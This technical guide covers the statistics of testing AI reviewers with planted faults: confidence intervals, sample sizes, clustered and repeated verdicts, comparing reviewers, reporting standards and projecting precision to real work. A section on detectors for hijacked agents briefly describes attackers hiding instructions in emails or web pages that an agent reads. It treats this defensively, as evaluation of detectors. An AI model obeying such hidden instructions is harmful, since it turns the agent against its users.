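Pair scores from separate and side-by-side judgments aren't comparable, even when they come from the same benchmark. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used PrimeVul's pairs and its four outcomes, but showed models both versions together and asked for two labels. Its scores therefore can't be compared with the 7% to 18% of PrimeVul pairs that models got right in separate judgments. A reviewer of new work normally has no corrected version for comparison, so the separate test is the better guide to how it will perform. A side-by-side run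 can still help show why a reviewer failed. If it reliably picks the faulty item when it sees both, it can detect the difference, and a better prompt or cut-off may be enough to improve its separate verdicts.

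## How many faulty and clean items are needed

A suite needs enough faulty items to measure the catch rate precisely and enough clean items to do the same for the false-alarm rate. In the running example, the reviewer catches 40 of 50 fabricated coefficients and flags 15 of 50 sound analyses. The 95% confidence intervals are 67% to 89% for the catch rate and 19% to 44% for the false-alarm rate. If the makers added 450 sound analyses and the reviewer flagged 30% of those too, the false-alarm interval would shrink to between 26% and 34%, but the catch-rate interval would not change.

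*Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists*, a study of dental X-rays, had 4,500 cases, of which 438 were positive and 4,062 negative. One AI model's sensitivity was 83.1%, with an interval 7 points wide, and its specificity was 89.0%, with an interval less than 2 points wide. The precision of the sensitivity estimate depended much more on the number of positive cases than on the total.

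### Planning each group

Suppose a tester expects a rate r and wants an interval that extends w on either side of the estimate. The number of items needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r)/w².

| Expected rate | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |
| 70% or 30% | 81 | 323 | 897 |
| 80% or 20% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 90% or 10% | 35 | 139 | 385 |
| 95% or 5% | (past 100% or 0%) | 73 | 203 |

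A tester who expects an 80% catch rate needs 62 faulty items to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. Estimating an expected 5% false-alarm rate to within 3 points takes 203 clean items. Halving either margin takes four times as many items. A tester with no idea what rate to expect can use the 50% row, which requires the most items.

Medical researchers often can't choose the numbers of sick and healthy people separately, because they test whoever comes to the clinic. Buderer (1996), in *Statistical Methodology*, showed how to allow for this. The researcher works out how many sick people are needed to estimate sensitivity and divides that by the share of people who are sick, does the same for healthy people and specificity, and recruits the larger of the two totals. *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence* used this method with an expected sensitivity of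 85%, a specificity of 74% and a prevalence of 25%, and calculated a sample of 192 participants. That total is consistent with a confidence interval of about 10 percentage points either side of the sensitivity estimate. Estimating specificity alone with the same precision would have needed only about 100 people.

The rarer the condition, the more the sample size needed to estimate sensitivity exceeds the one needed for specificity. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* gives totals for a confidence interval with a total width of 10 percentage points, assuming an expected sensitivity of 50% and specificity of 95%. Sensitivity requires 8,040 people and specificity 99 at 5% prevalence, compared with 804 and 188 at 50% prevalence. Both sensitivity totals are set by the need for 402 people with the condition, who make up only one in 20 of those sampled at 5% prevalence.

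The makers of a planted-fault suite can simply create the faulty items they need. They have to do Buderer's division only if they mix planted faults into ordinary work at a fixed low rate. (If the budget fixes the total instead, the question is how to split it between faulty and clean items.)

### Wilson and exact intervals

The planning formula comes from the textbook interval, the observed rate r plus or minus 1.96 × √[r(1 − r)/n]. This interval is good enough for planning but poor for reporting results from a small suite. Its width depends on the observed rate, so it is too narrow when a reviewer happens to score near 0% or 100%, and its width is zero at exactly 0% or 100%.

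A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the textbook interval often falls short of this, and erratically. With 100 items, it contains a true rate of 10.6% in 95.2% of tests but a true rate of 10.7% in only 91.1%. More items don't always help. The interval contains a true rate of 0.5% in 94.5% of tests with 591 items but in only 79.2% with 592. It drops because, with 592 clean items, a single false alarm gives an interval that ends just below 0.5%, and a reviewer with a true rate of 0.5% raises exactly one false alarm about 15% of the time.

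The usual rules of thumb, such as requiring at least five expected successes and five expected failures, don't prevent this. With 40 items and a true rate of 50%, a tester would expect 20 of each, yet the interval contains the true rate only 91.9% of the time.

The **Wilson interval** contains every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and it calculates the spread separately for each candidate rate. For x flags on n items, with r = x/n, the limits are

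(x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± [1.96√n/(n + 3.84)] × √[r(1 − r) + 0.96/n].

| Items in the group | 50% observed | 80% observed | 90% observed | 100% observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30–70% | 58–92% | 70–97% | 84–100% |
| 50 | 37–63% | 67–89% | 79–96% | 93–100% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 71–87% | 83–94% | 96–100% |
| 300 | 44–56% | 75–84% | 86–93% | 99–100% |

The table also works for false-alarm rates if the reader subtracts each percentage from 100%. For example, a reviewer that flags 10% of 50 clean items has an interval of 4% to 21%.

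The **exact interval**, also called Clopper-Pearson, is calculated from the binomial distribution. Its upper limit is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a result at or below the observed one, and its lower limit is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a result at or above it. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary. For 40 catches out of 50, it runs from 66% to 90%.

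Brown and colleagues call the exact interval wastefully conservative and prefer Wilson's, or a similar Bayesian one, for 40 or fewer items. For more than 40, they recommend adding two flags and two clearances to the counts and then using the textbook formula, a shortcut that is nearly as good. Wilson's interval is less reliable when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%. With 100 clean items and a true false-alarm rate just under 0.18%, it contains the true rate only about 84% of the time. The exact interval is therefore better for a tester who needs a guarantee about a very low rate.

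*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook interval for language model evaluations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) accepts it for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small ones. In the latter paper's simulations with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Few planted-fault suites have thousands of items, and Wilson's interval takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use the textbook interval instead.

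### No false alarms

A reviewer with a true false-alarm rate F clears all n clean items with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. The exact two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, so its upper limit is the F that makes this probability 2.5%, which is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). A tester who only wants to show that the rate is low can put the whole 5% at the upper end and use 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

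| Clean items, none flagged | Upper limit, two-sided 95% | Upper limit, one-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 17.6% | 14.6% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Showing that the false-alarm rate is under 1% takes 299 clean items without an alarm by the one-sided standard, or 368 by the stricter two-sided standard. Allowing one alarm raises the one-sided number to 473. The tester should decide beforehand whether to allow an alarm, because someone who starts with 299 items, sees an alarm and then extends the suite to 473 has had two chances to pass.

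The same formula gives a lower limit on the true catch rate when a reviewer catches every planted fault. DeepSeek V4 Flash, acting as an "auditor", caught all 48 rigged backtests and flagged none of the 48 clean ones. Its true catch rate could be as low as 93%, and its true false-alarm rate as high as 7%.

### ARATest

The row for 19 items comes from He and colleagues' test of ARATest, a rule-based claim checker that caught all 553 of their planted faults. Neither ARATest nor the study's two AI judges raised a false alarm on the 19 clean controls, but He and colleagues call this weak evidence about specificity. The two-sided upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 18%, and a checker that wrongly rejected one sound claim in ten would still accept all 19 about 14% of the time.

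The study began with far more than 19 clean records. He and colleagues took results from two machine-learning papers and used a program to alter the tables. It swapped a method's score with its baseline's, changed one score by one unit in the last digit, or shifted either score far enough to make the claim false. They kept an alteration only if it changed whether the claim was true. Each of the 553 altered tables was paired with its original, and 18 further controls brought the total to 1,124 records.

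But many of these records were identical, and merging the duplicates left 504, of which 485 contradicted the claim. The 265 originals from one paper merged into one record, which already contradicted another part of the claim, so it couldn't serve as a control. A suite that generates hundreds of faults from a few tables will have this problem, because copying an original doesn't produce another clean item.

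The AI judges' false-alarm rate of zero seems to be based on even fewer items. The results suggest that the judge without a calculator correctly returned "holds" on 17 of the controls and the judge with a calculator on 12. A limit on input length caused most of the calculator judge's failures. If that judge gave a usable verdict on only 12 controls, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 26%.

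The catch rates also depend on the scoring rule, which credited a judge only for citing a comparison that the planted fault affected. The judge without a calculator caught 342 faults, or 62%, but in 127 of its 211 misses it had correctly rejected the claim because of a different comparison. Counting those as catches would raise its rate to 85%.

### Several faults in one document

All these intervals assume that items are independent, but faults in the same document aren't. A reviewer that misunderstands a paper may miss every fault in it.

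ARATest shows how badly the assumption of independence can fail. If its 553 faults were independent, the interval for the judge without a calculator would run from 58% to 66%. But this judge caught 72% of the faults in one paper and 51% in the other, both outside that interval. The judge with a calculator did worse on the first paper (60%) and better on the second (55%). A third paper could reverse the overall ranking. He and colleagues sensibly reported these results without intervals.

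The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a document are. It is 0 if knowing that the reviewer caught one fault says nothing about the others, and 1 if the reviewer always catches all of a document's faults or none. With m faults in each document, the variance of the catch rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The number of faults divided by the design effect is the number of independent faults that would provide the same information. With 10 faults in each of 10 papers and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 100 faults provide as much information as about 53 independent ones.

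| How the 100 faults are spread | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 papers, 1 fault each | 100 | 100 |
| 50 papers, 2 faults each | 91 | 77 |
| 20 papers, 5 faults each | 71 | 45 |
| 10 papers, 10 faults each | 53 | 27 |

The effect on real benchmarks varies a lot. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 10% larger.

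When every paper has the same number of faults, the simplest correction is to treat each paper's catch rate as one observation. Suppose a reviewer checks ten papers with ten faults each and catches 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 6, 4 and 4 of them. The total is 71 out of 100. Treating the faults as independent gives a standard error of 4.5 points and a 95% interval of 61% to 79%. Treating each paper as one observation raises the standard error to 6.6 points. With only ten observations, the multiplier is also 2.26 (from the t distribution) instead of 1.96, so the interval is 56% to 86%.

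Resampling by document, or the cluster bootstrap, also works when papers have different numbers of faults:

1. Draw ten papers at random from the ten, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the faults in each paper drawn, and calculate the catch rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

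*Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* uses this method for medical images. It explains that patients should be drawn rather than lesions, because another study would have different patients but each patient has a fixed set of lesions. The dental X-ray study drew whole patients 5,000 times. Its intervals are about as wide as those from the textbook formula for independent cases, so grouping probably mattered little there.

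Resampling can't make up for a shortage of documents. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, ordinary and corrected textbook intervals were both too narrow for small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the groups performed well throughout. Resampling also fails when the reviewer makes no mistakes, because every draw then gives the same perfect score. The tester can then use the zero-alarm formula with the number of documents in place of the number of items, which is conservative.

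### Repeated runs

An AI reviewer's repeated verdicts on the same item are not independent, because a reviewer that misses a fault once is likely to miss it again. Five runs on each of 50 faulty items produce 250 verdicts, but they give less information about how often the reviewer misses faults than one run on each of 250 faulty items would.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this with 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. On average, a model's five attempts all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744. If a reviewer's verdicts were equally correlated, the 250 verdicts from five runs on 50 items would give about as much information as single verdicts on 63 independent items, only 13 more than one run provides.

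Repeated verdicts from AI judges can be even more strongly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models decide ten times whether each answer matched a reference, a task closer to a reviewer's than programming is. On the balanced half of their test, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts on an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that the correlation depends on the items as well as the model, so a value from one test suite may not suit another.

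In Miller's worked example, unlimited repetition would remove two thirds of the variance, assuming that the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. In Zhou and colleagues' data, it would remove only about a quarter for the median model, narrowing the interval by 14%. Their models ran at a fairly low temperature, and repetition would reduce the variance more if the output were more random. Miller points out that lowering the temperature just to get steadier results is a bad idea because it changes the model under test.

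Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all the verdicts made the interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. For performance on the same 99 problems, where the only uncertainty is how the model's answers vary, the pooled interval was about twice the correct width. Most testers want to know about new work, so they should calculate the share of runs in which the reviewer flagged each item and treat each item's share as a single result.

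Two or three runs per item are still worthwhile, because a single run can't show how much the reviewer varies. In the ARATest study, the judge without a calculator gave the same verdict in all five runs on 396 of the 504 records, and the judge with a calculator did so on only 259. Zhou and colleagues also estimate that repetition is worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, as a fault that an expert has to plant and check surely does. But users will run the reviewer once, and a majority vote over five runs doesn't measure its single-run performance.

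### Matched twins

A reviewer's verdicts on a faulty item and its clean twin are related too. This doesn't affect the separate intervals for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, because each group contains only one member of each pair. It does affect the interval for Youden's J. If R is the share of pairs with both verdicts right and W the share with both wrong, the standard error of J over n pairs is

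√{[R + W − (R − W)²]/n}.

In the running example, where J is 0.5, the standard error is 0.086 if the two verdicts in a pair are independent (both right in 28 pairs and both wrong in 3). It falls to 0.071 if the verdicts agree as often as possible (both right in 25 pairs and both wrong in none). More agreement between the verdicts therefore lowers pair accuracy but makes the estimate of J more precise.

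In suites with several faulty versions of each original, the tester should resample by original, keeping all of an original's faulty versions and clean twins together.

### Intervals for both rates at once

If results on the faulty and clean items are independent, a 95% interval for the catch rate and another for the false-alarm rate will both contain their true rates only about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Using 97.5% intervals raises this to at least 95%, even if the results are related, because their chances of error add up to at most 5%.

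The change replaces 1.96 with 2.24 in the formulas. In the running example, the interval for the catch rate widens from 67–89% to 65–90%, and the interval for the false-alarm rate widens from 19–44% to 18–46%. Keeping the original widths would take about 31% more items, so estimating a catch rate of 80% to within ±10 points would take 81 faulty items instead of 62.

The wider intervals suit a tester who wants to state a range for both rates together. They aren't necessary when a reviewer has to meet both of two pass marks, such as catching at least 70% of faults and flagging at most 10% of clean items. A reviewer that falls short on one rate can pass only if the interval for that rate is wrong, so adding the second requirement doesn't make it more likely to pass by luck.

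### Comparing two reviewers on the same items

Suppose reviewers A and B judge the same 100 faulty items, and A catches 80 while B catches 70. Because they share the items, a hard set would have lowered both scores. Their Wilson intervals, 71–87% and 60–78%, don't account for this, so the overlap between them isn't enough to tell whether the difference is due to chance.

McNemar's test uses only the items on which the reviewers disagree:

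| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 65 | 15 |
| A misses | 5 | 15 |

The reviewers disagree on 20 items, and A is right on 15 of them. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin flip, and a split of 15 to 5 or worse would occur 4.1% of the time. This is just significant at the 5% level. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.10. The interval for the difference is

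[b − c ± 1.96√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)]/n,

where b and c are the two kinds of disagreement. Here it runs from 1.5 to 18.5 points.

The same totals can lead to a different conclusion. If A alone had caught 30 faults and B alone 20, A would still lead by 80 to 70, but the p-value would be 0.20. Readers can do this test if they have each reviewer's published verdict on every item, but usually not from the totals alone.

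The tester has to run the test again on the clean items. Suppose A flags 18 of 100 and B flags 10, including 11 that only A flags and 3 that only B flags, which gives a p-value of 0.057. A catches more faults but probably also raises more false alarms, and its J is 0.62 against B's 0.60. The results are good evidence that A flags more readily, but hardly any evidence that it is better at telling faulty items from clean ones.

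Totals are sometimes enough to compare two reviewers, even without knowing which items each got wrong. In Mahmud's hardware test, GPT-4.1 missed two of 114 bugs and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four. McNemar's p-value can't be below 0.5 whichever bugs those were, so GPT-4.1's lead in catch rate could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 also rejected 67 correct modules and Haiku rejected two, a difference that is statistically significant however much the two sets overlap.

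When there are few disagreements, the tester should use the exact coin-flip calculation. *evalci*, a free Python library for comparing models (Chandrahas, 2026), does this below 25 disagreements and uses an approximation above that. It also calculates Wilson and exact intervals and resamples whole groups.

A comparison often needs more items than a single rate does. Miller gives a formula for the number needed to detect a difference δ. For yes-or-no verdicts, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, it becomes

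n = 7.85 × (D − δ²)/δ²,

where D is the share of items on which the reviewers disagree. If they disagree on 20% of faults, detecting a 10-point difference takes 150 faulty items, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 620. So the 100 items in the example were too few, and the tester was a little lucky to get a significant result.

Comparing many reviewers makes it more likely that some difference will look significant by chance. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, and corrected for all 36 possible comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't compare the models question by question, which might have separated more of them. Twelve reviewers, as in Mahmud's test, make 66 pairs. Under Holm's correction, which Chandrahas used, the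 smallest p-value then has to be below 0.05/66, about 0.0008. Even if the same reviewer were right every time two reviewers disagreed, they would need to disagree on at least 12 items to reach that threshold.

McNemar's test also assumes independent items. If the faults are grouped within documents, the tester should resample whole documents, keep both reviewers' verdicts on each, and calculate the difference between the reviewers' rates in each resample.

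## Reporting results and projecting them to real work

"The reviewer caught 80% of the planted faults" is too little information for anyone who wants to predict how the reviewer will do on real work. A minimum report of a planted-fault test should give:

- the counts in all four cells (catches, misses, false alarms and correct clearances)
- the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, each with a confidence interval
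- the share of items that are faulty
- the source of the clean controls, how the makers checked them and how many are hard
- the rule for crediting a catch
- the number of items per prompt or session
- the instructions to the reviewer, including any hint about how common faults are.

### Comparison with STARD

Medical researchers have a similar list for studies of diagnostic tests, called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). It dates from 2003, and Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, revised it to 30 items. Most of the minimum report has a counterpart there:

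| Planted-fault report | STARD 2015 |
|---|---|
| Counts in the four cells | Cross tabulation of test results against the true condition (item 23) |
| Rates with intervals | Estimates of accuracy and their precision (item 24) |
| Share of faulty items | No separate item, but it follows from the cross tabulation |
| Kinds of clean control | Other diagnoses among people without the condition (item 21b) |
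| Credit rule and any cut-off | Definition of a positive result, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance (item 12a) |
| Instructions to the reviewer | Information available to the people who read the test (item 13a) |
| Items per prompt or session | No counterpart |

STARD also covers details that makers of planted-fault suites often leave out. Researchers should report the severity of disease among the patients, which corresponds to the difficulty of the planted faults. They should explain how they chose the sample size and how they handled indeterminate results and missing data. They should also disclose whether the people who established the true diagnosis knew the test result, which for a suite means whether the adjudicators knew which reviewer had raised each flag.

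*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) added 18 new or modified items for medical AI, on topics such as datasets, how researchers evaluated the AI and whether it is biased against some groups.

Checklists have a limited effect on reporting. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which studies published after the 2003 STARD list reported only 1.4 more items on average. A fully reported study can also be badly designed, and the EQUATOR Network, in *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*, advises against using the list to appraise a study's design. For example, a suite with 19 clean controls is too small to show a low false-alarm rate, even if it is fully described.

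### A model report

Here is a report for an invented suite of data analyses, some with a fabricated regression coefficient.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | Agent X, version 2.1, able to open files and run code |
| Faulty items | 100 analyses with one fabricated coefficient each; 50 are blatant (more than double the true value) and 50 are subtle |
| Clean controls | 200 analyses: 100 matched twins, 60 untouched originals and 40 hard controls that experts had once questioned |
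| Check on the labels | A program ran every script and compared the output with the reported coefficients |
| Share of faulty items | 33% |
| Presentation | One item per prompt, one run per item, each in a fresh session |
| Instructions | "Review this analysis, then flag or clear it", with no mention of planted faults or their frequency |
| Credit rule | Any flag counts towards the two main rates; a credited catch must name the fabricated coefficient |
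| Abstentions and failed calls | The prompt did not allow abstentions, and no calls failed |
| Sample size | Chosen to estimate a catch rate of 80% to within 8 points and a false-alarm rate of 5% to within 3 |

| Items | Flagged | Cleared | Share flagged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All faulty (100)** | 80 | 20 | 80% (71–87%) |
| Blatant (50) | 48 | 2 | 96% (87–99%) |
| Subtle (50) | 32 | 18 | 64% (50–76%) |
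| **All clean (200)** | 10 | 190 | 5% (3–9%) |
| Ordinary, including twins (160) | 4 | 156 | 2.5% (1–6%) |
| Hard (40) | 6 | 34 | 15% (7–29%) |

Of the 80 flags on faulty items, 72 named the fabricated coefficient, so the credited catch rate is 72% (63–80%).

The breakdown by difficulty takes four extra rows and lets readers adapt the results to the mix of cases they expect. A reader who expects 80% of real fabrications to be subtle would calculate a catch rate of 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 96% = 70%. A reader who expects only 5% of sound analyses to look odd would calculate a false-alarm rate of 3.1% in the same way.

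### Projecting precision to another fault rate

Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on how common faults are, so the precision in a suite is no guide to the precision in real work. A reader can calculate it for any fault rate p from the catch rate (Se, for sensitivity) and the false-alarm rate (FPR, for false-positive rate):

precision = p·Se / [p·Se + (1 − p)·FPR].

| Faulty share of real work | 90% catches, 10% false alarms | 80% catches, 5% false alarms | 80% catches, 1% false alarms |
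|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 64% | 90% |
| 5% | 32% | 46% | 81% |
| 2% | 16% | 25% | 62% |
| 1% | 8% | 14% | 45% |

When the reviewer in the first column flags an item, it is right 90% of the time if half the items are faulty and about 8% of the time if 1% are. In the 1% case, catching every fault would raise precision only to 9%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 15%. When faults are rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines precision because almost all the items are clean.

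Most readers find whole numbers easier to understand. If Agent X reviews 1,000 real analyses and 20 are faulty, it should catch 16, miss 4 and raise 49 false alarms. About a quarter of its flags would be right. Of the 935 analyses it clears, 4 would be faulty, or 0.4%, down from 2% before the review.

The projected precision also needs an interval. The suite's results are consistent with a false-alarm rate of 3% to 9% for Agent X, and at a 2% fault rate that range alone gives a precision of 15% to 37%. If users need flags that name the real fault, the numerator should use the credited catch rate of 72%, which lowers the projected precision from 25% to 22%.

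These projections assume that the reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same when faults become rarer. That assumption is safe only if the reviewer is a model that gets each item in a fresh call and the items are of the same kind as those in the test.

### Detectors for hijacked agents

Projections also depend on what the clean items are like. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured this effect in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The detectors they studied read records of agents' tool calls after each run and flag the hijacked runs. In 11 earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

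One of their own detectors, a simple statistical model that used tool names and features such as run length, had an AUC of 0.879. At a cut-off fixed on the training data, it caught 77% of the hijacked runs and flagged 19% of the clean ones. If 2% of real runs were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every hijacked run it caught.

The clean runs included 600 ordinary ones and 225 hard ones, and the detector flagged the hard ones more than three times as often:

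| Clean runs | False-alarm rate | Precision if 2% of runs are hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard (the test's mix) | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Abbasi and colleagues conclude that precision depends as much on the mix of clean cases as on prevalence. With the test's own mix, prevalence would have to rise from 1% to about 3.2% to change precision as much as going from all hard runs to none. The conclusion is therefore fair for a team that knows its attack rate to within a factor of three. For a team that knows only that its rate is between 1% and 10%, prevalence matters more, because precision would range from 4% to 31%.

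One recommendation is to state the mix of clean cases behind every precision figure and to give a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of clean case. Agent X's report contains enough data to do this. At a 2% fault rate, the agent's projected precision is 34% if 5% of sound analyses are hard cases and 16% if half are.

Another detector, which used the full text of each run, flagged none of the 825 clean runs. This gave it a projected precision of 100%, but the exact upper limit on its false-alarm rate was 0.4%, so its true precision could be as low as 77% when only one run in 50 is faulty.

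### Estimating the real fault rate

A team that doesn't know how common faults are can work backwards from how often the reviewer flags real work. In this notation, Collot and colleagues' formula for the rate that an imperfect judge reports is

flag rate = p·Se + (1 − p)·FPR.

Solving for p gives

p = (flag rate − FPR) / (Se − FPR).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening. If Agent X flags 8% of real analyses, the estimated fault rate is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 4%.

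*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge's raw flag rate is too high when the true fault rate is low, and too low when it is high. For Agent X, false alarms and misses cancel out when 20% of the analyses are faulty. Below 20%, false alarms outnumber misses and the flag rate is too high, while above 20% it is too low.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval for the fault rate that accounts for uncertainty in the flag rate and in the reviewer's two error rates. Suppose the 8% comes from 80 flags on 1,000 real analyses. The interval would then run from 0% to about 8%, so the data are compatible with almost no faults. About three quarters of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 200 clean controls. Reviewing a million more real analyses would barely narrow the interval,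 but increasing the clean controls to 2,000 would cut its width by about 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest testing about ten faulty and ten clean items first, then using the results to decide how to split the rest.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest handles this problem. An AI model labels a daily sample of posts to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. If 0.1% of views are violations, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that about half of the apparent violations are false. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate internally, and as a rule of thumb corrects it once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. Agent X is far past that point, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a measured rate of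 8%.

### When the estimate breaks down

**A flag rate below the false-alarm rate gives a negative estimate.** If Agent X flagged 4% of real analyses, the estimated fault rate would be −1.3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* journals, set such estimates to zero. The AI classifier it used to judge whether two review comments were similar had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any match rate below 3.2% became zero. A zero obtained this way means only that the flags can't be told apart from false alarms, and it needs an interval like any other estimate.

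**The reviewer flags nothing.** Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated gate that passes or fails conversations with a food-ordering agent. The gate failed none of 100 conversations in which a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. It responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and ignored the scores of the AI judge that read each conversation. In another set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125 and the gate failed none of them. The formula can't estimate the fault rate from a signal that doesn't respond to faults. If the gate were known to catch 20% of faulty conversations, failing none of 100 conversations would limit the fault rate to just under a fifth, but its catch rate for these defects may be zero.

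Zhang and colleagues estimated the fault rate that a 10% flag rate would imply if the judge catches about a fifth of defects. They had not measured the judge's false-alarm rate, so they tried values from 0% to 5%, which gave estimated fault rates from 29% to 56%. Their catch rate was the share of recurring problems that the gate had found, but their flag rate counted individual turns or conversations, and they acknowledge that the formula needs both in the same unit. For the same reason, a catch rate per planted fault should not be used in the formula with a flag rate per paper.

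**A study can have too few clean items to estimate specificity reliably.** *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected estimates were below zero.

**The corrected estimate is less reliable when the reviewer barely distinguishes faulty work from clean work.** The correction divides by Se − FPR, which is Youden's J. When J is 0.75, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by 1.3 points. A reviewer that catches 95% of faults but flags 80% of clean items has a J of 0.15, so the same error moves the estimate by 6.7 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance grows with 1/J² and cites earlier work in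 which the corrected estimate could have a larger average error than the raw one.

**The error rates were measured on different work.** Fiedler had AI judges mark exam answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 had nearly the same J for both (0.64 and 0.67). On biology, its J was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates can then be worse than not correcting them. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, it led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. A test suite made from one AI model's analyses may likewise give the wrong error rates for another model's.

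### Whether the rates carry over

Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of faulty items differs between the test and real use. But this holds only if the reviewer's verdict depends only on whether the item is faulty. In practice, it also depends on how well hidden the fault is and how odd the fault-free work looks, and both can differ between the test suite and real work.

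Planted faults can be easier to catch than real ones. In Mahmud's test, ten of the 12 models missed artificial bugs less often than real bugs. Mahmud suggests the reason is that an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one sits in code that a model generated to look right. The difference in miss rates would hardly affect a projection of precision, since the catch rate was high for both kinds. But using the artificial bugs to predict how many faulty designs the models would miss would have given a third of the true number.

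Clumsy editing can have the same effect. In *Beyond Imitation*, people rated 50 of the AI-written contradictions and found that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

Medical tests provide the most evidence on how catch and false-alarm rates vary between settings. In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies where the disease was most common with the quarter where it was rarest. Where it was most common, the odds that a test detected a sick person were 1.47 times as high, and the odds that it cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate where the disease is rare would therefore have rates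 of about 85% and 10% where it is common.

An earlier study by Leeflang and colleagues, which Murad and colleagues set out to extend, covered 23 meta-analyses. It also found that specificity tended to fall as prevalence rose, but found no consistent pattern for sensitivity. Some rates changed by as much as 40 percentage points between settings, enough to make a projection from one clinic to another useless.

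Sensitivity and specificity probably vary with prevalence mainly because the mix of patients changes too. A hospital clinic sees more disease than a family doctor does, and the disease tends to be more severe, which makes it easier to detect. The clinic's healthy patients are also easier to mistake for sick ones, because they were referred with symptoms. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reproduces the pattern with a single trait and a fixed cut-off. As the whole population becomes healthier, prevalence and sensitivity fall and specificity rises.

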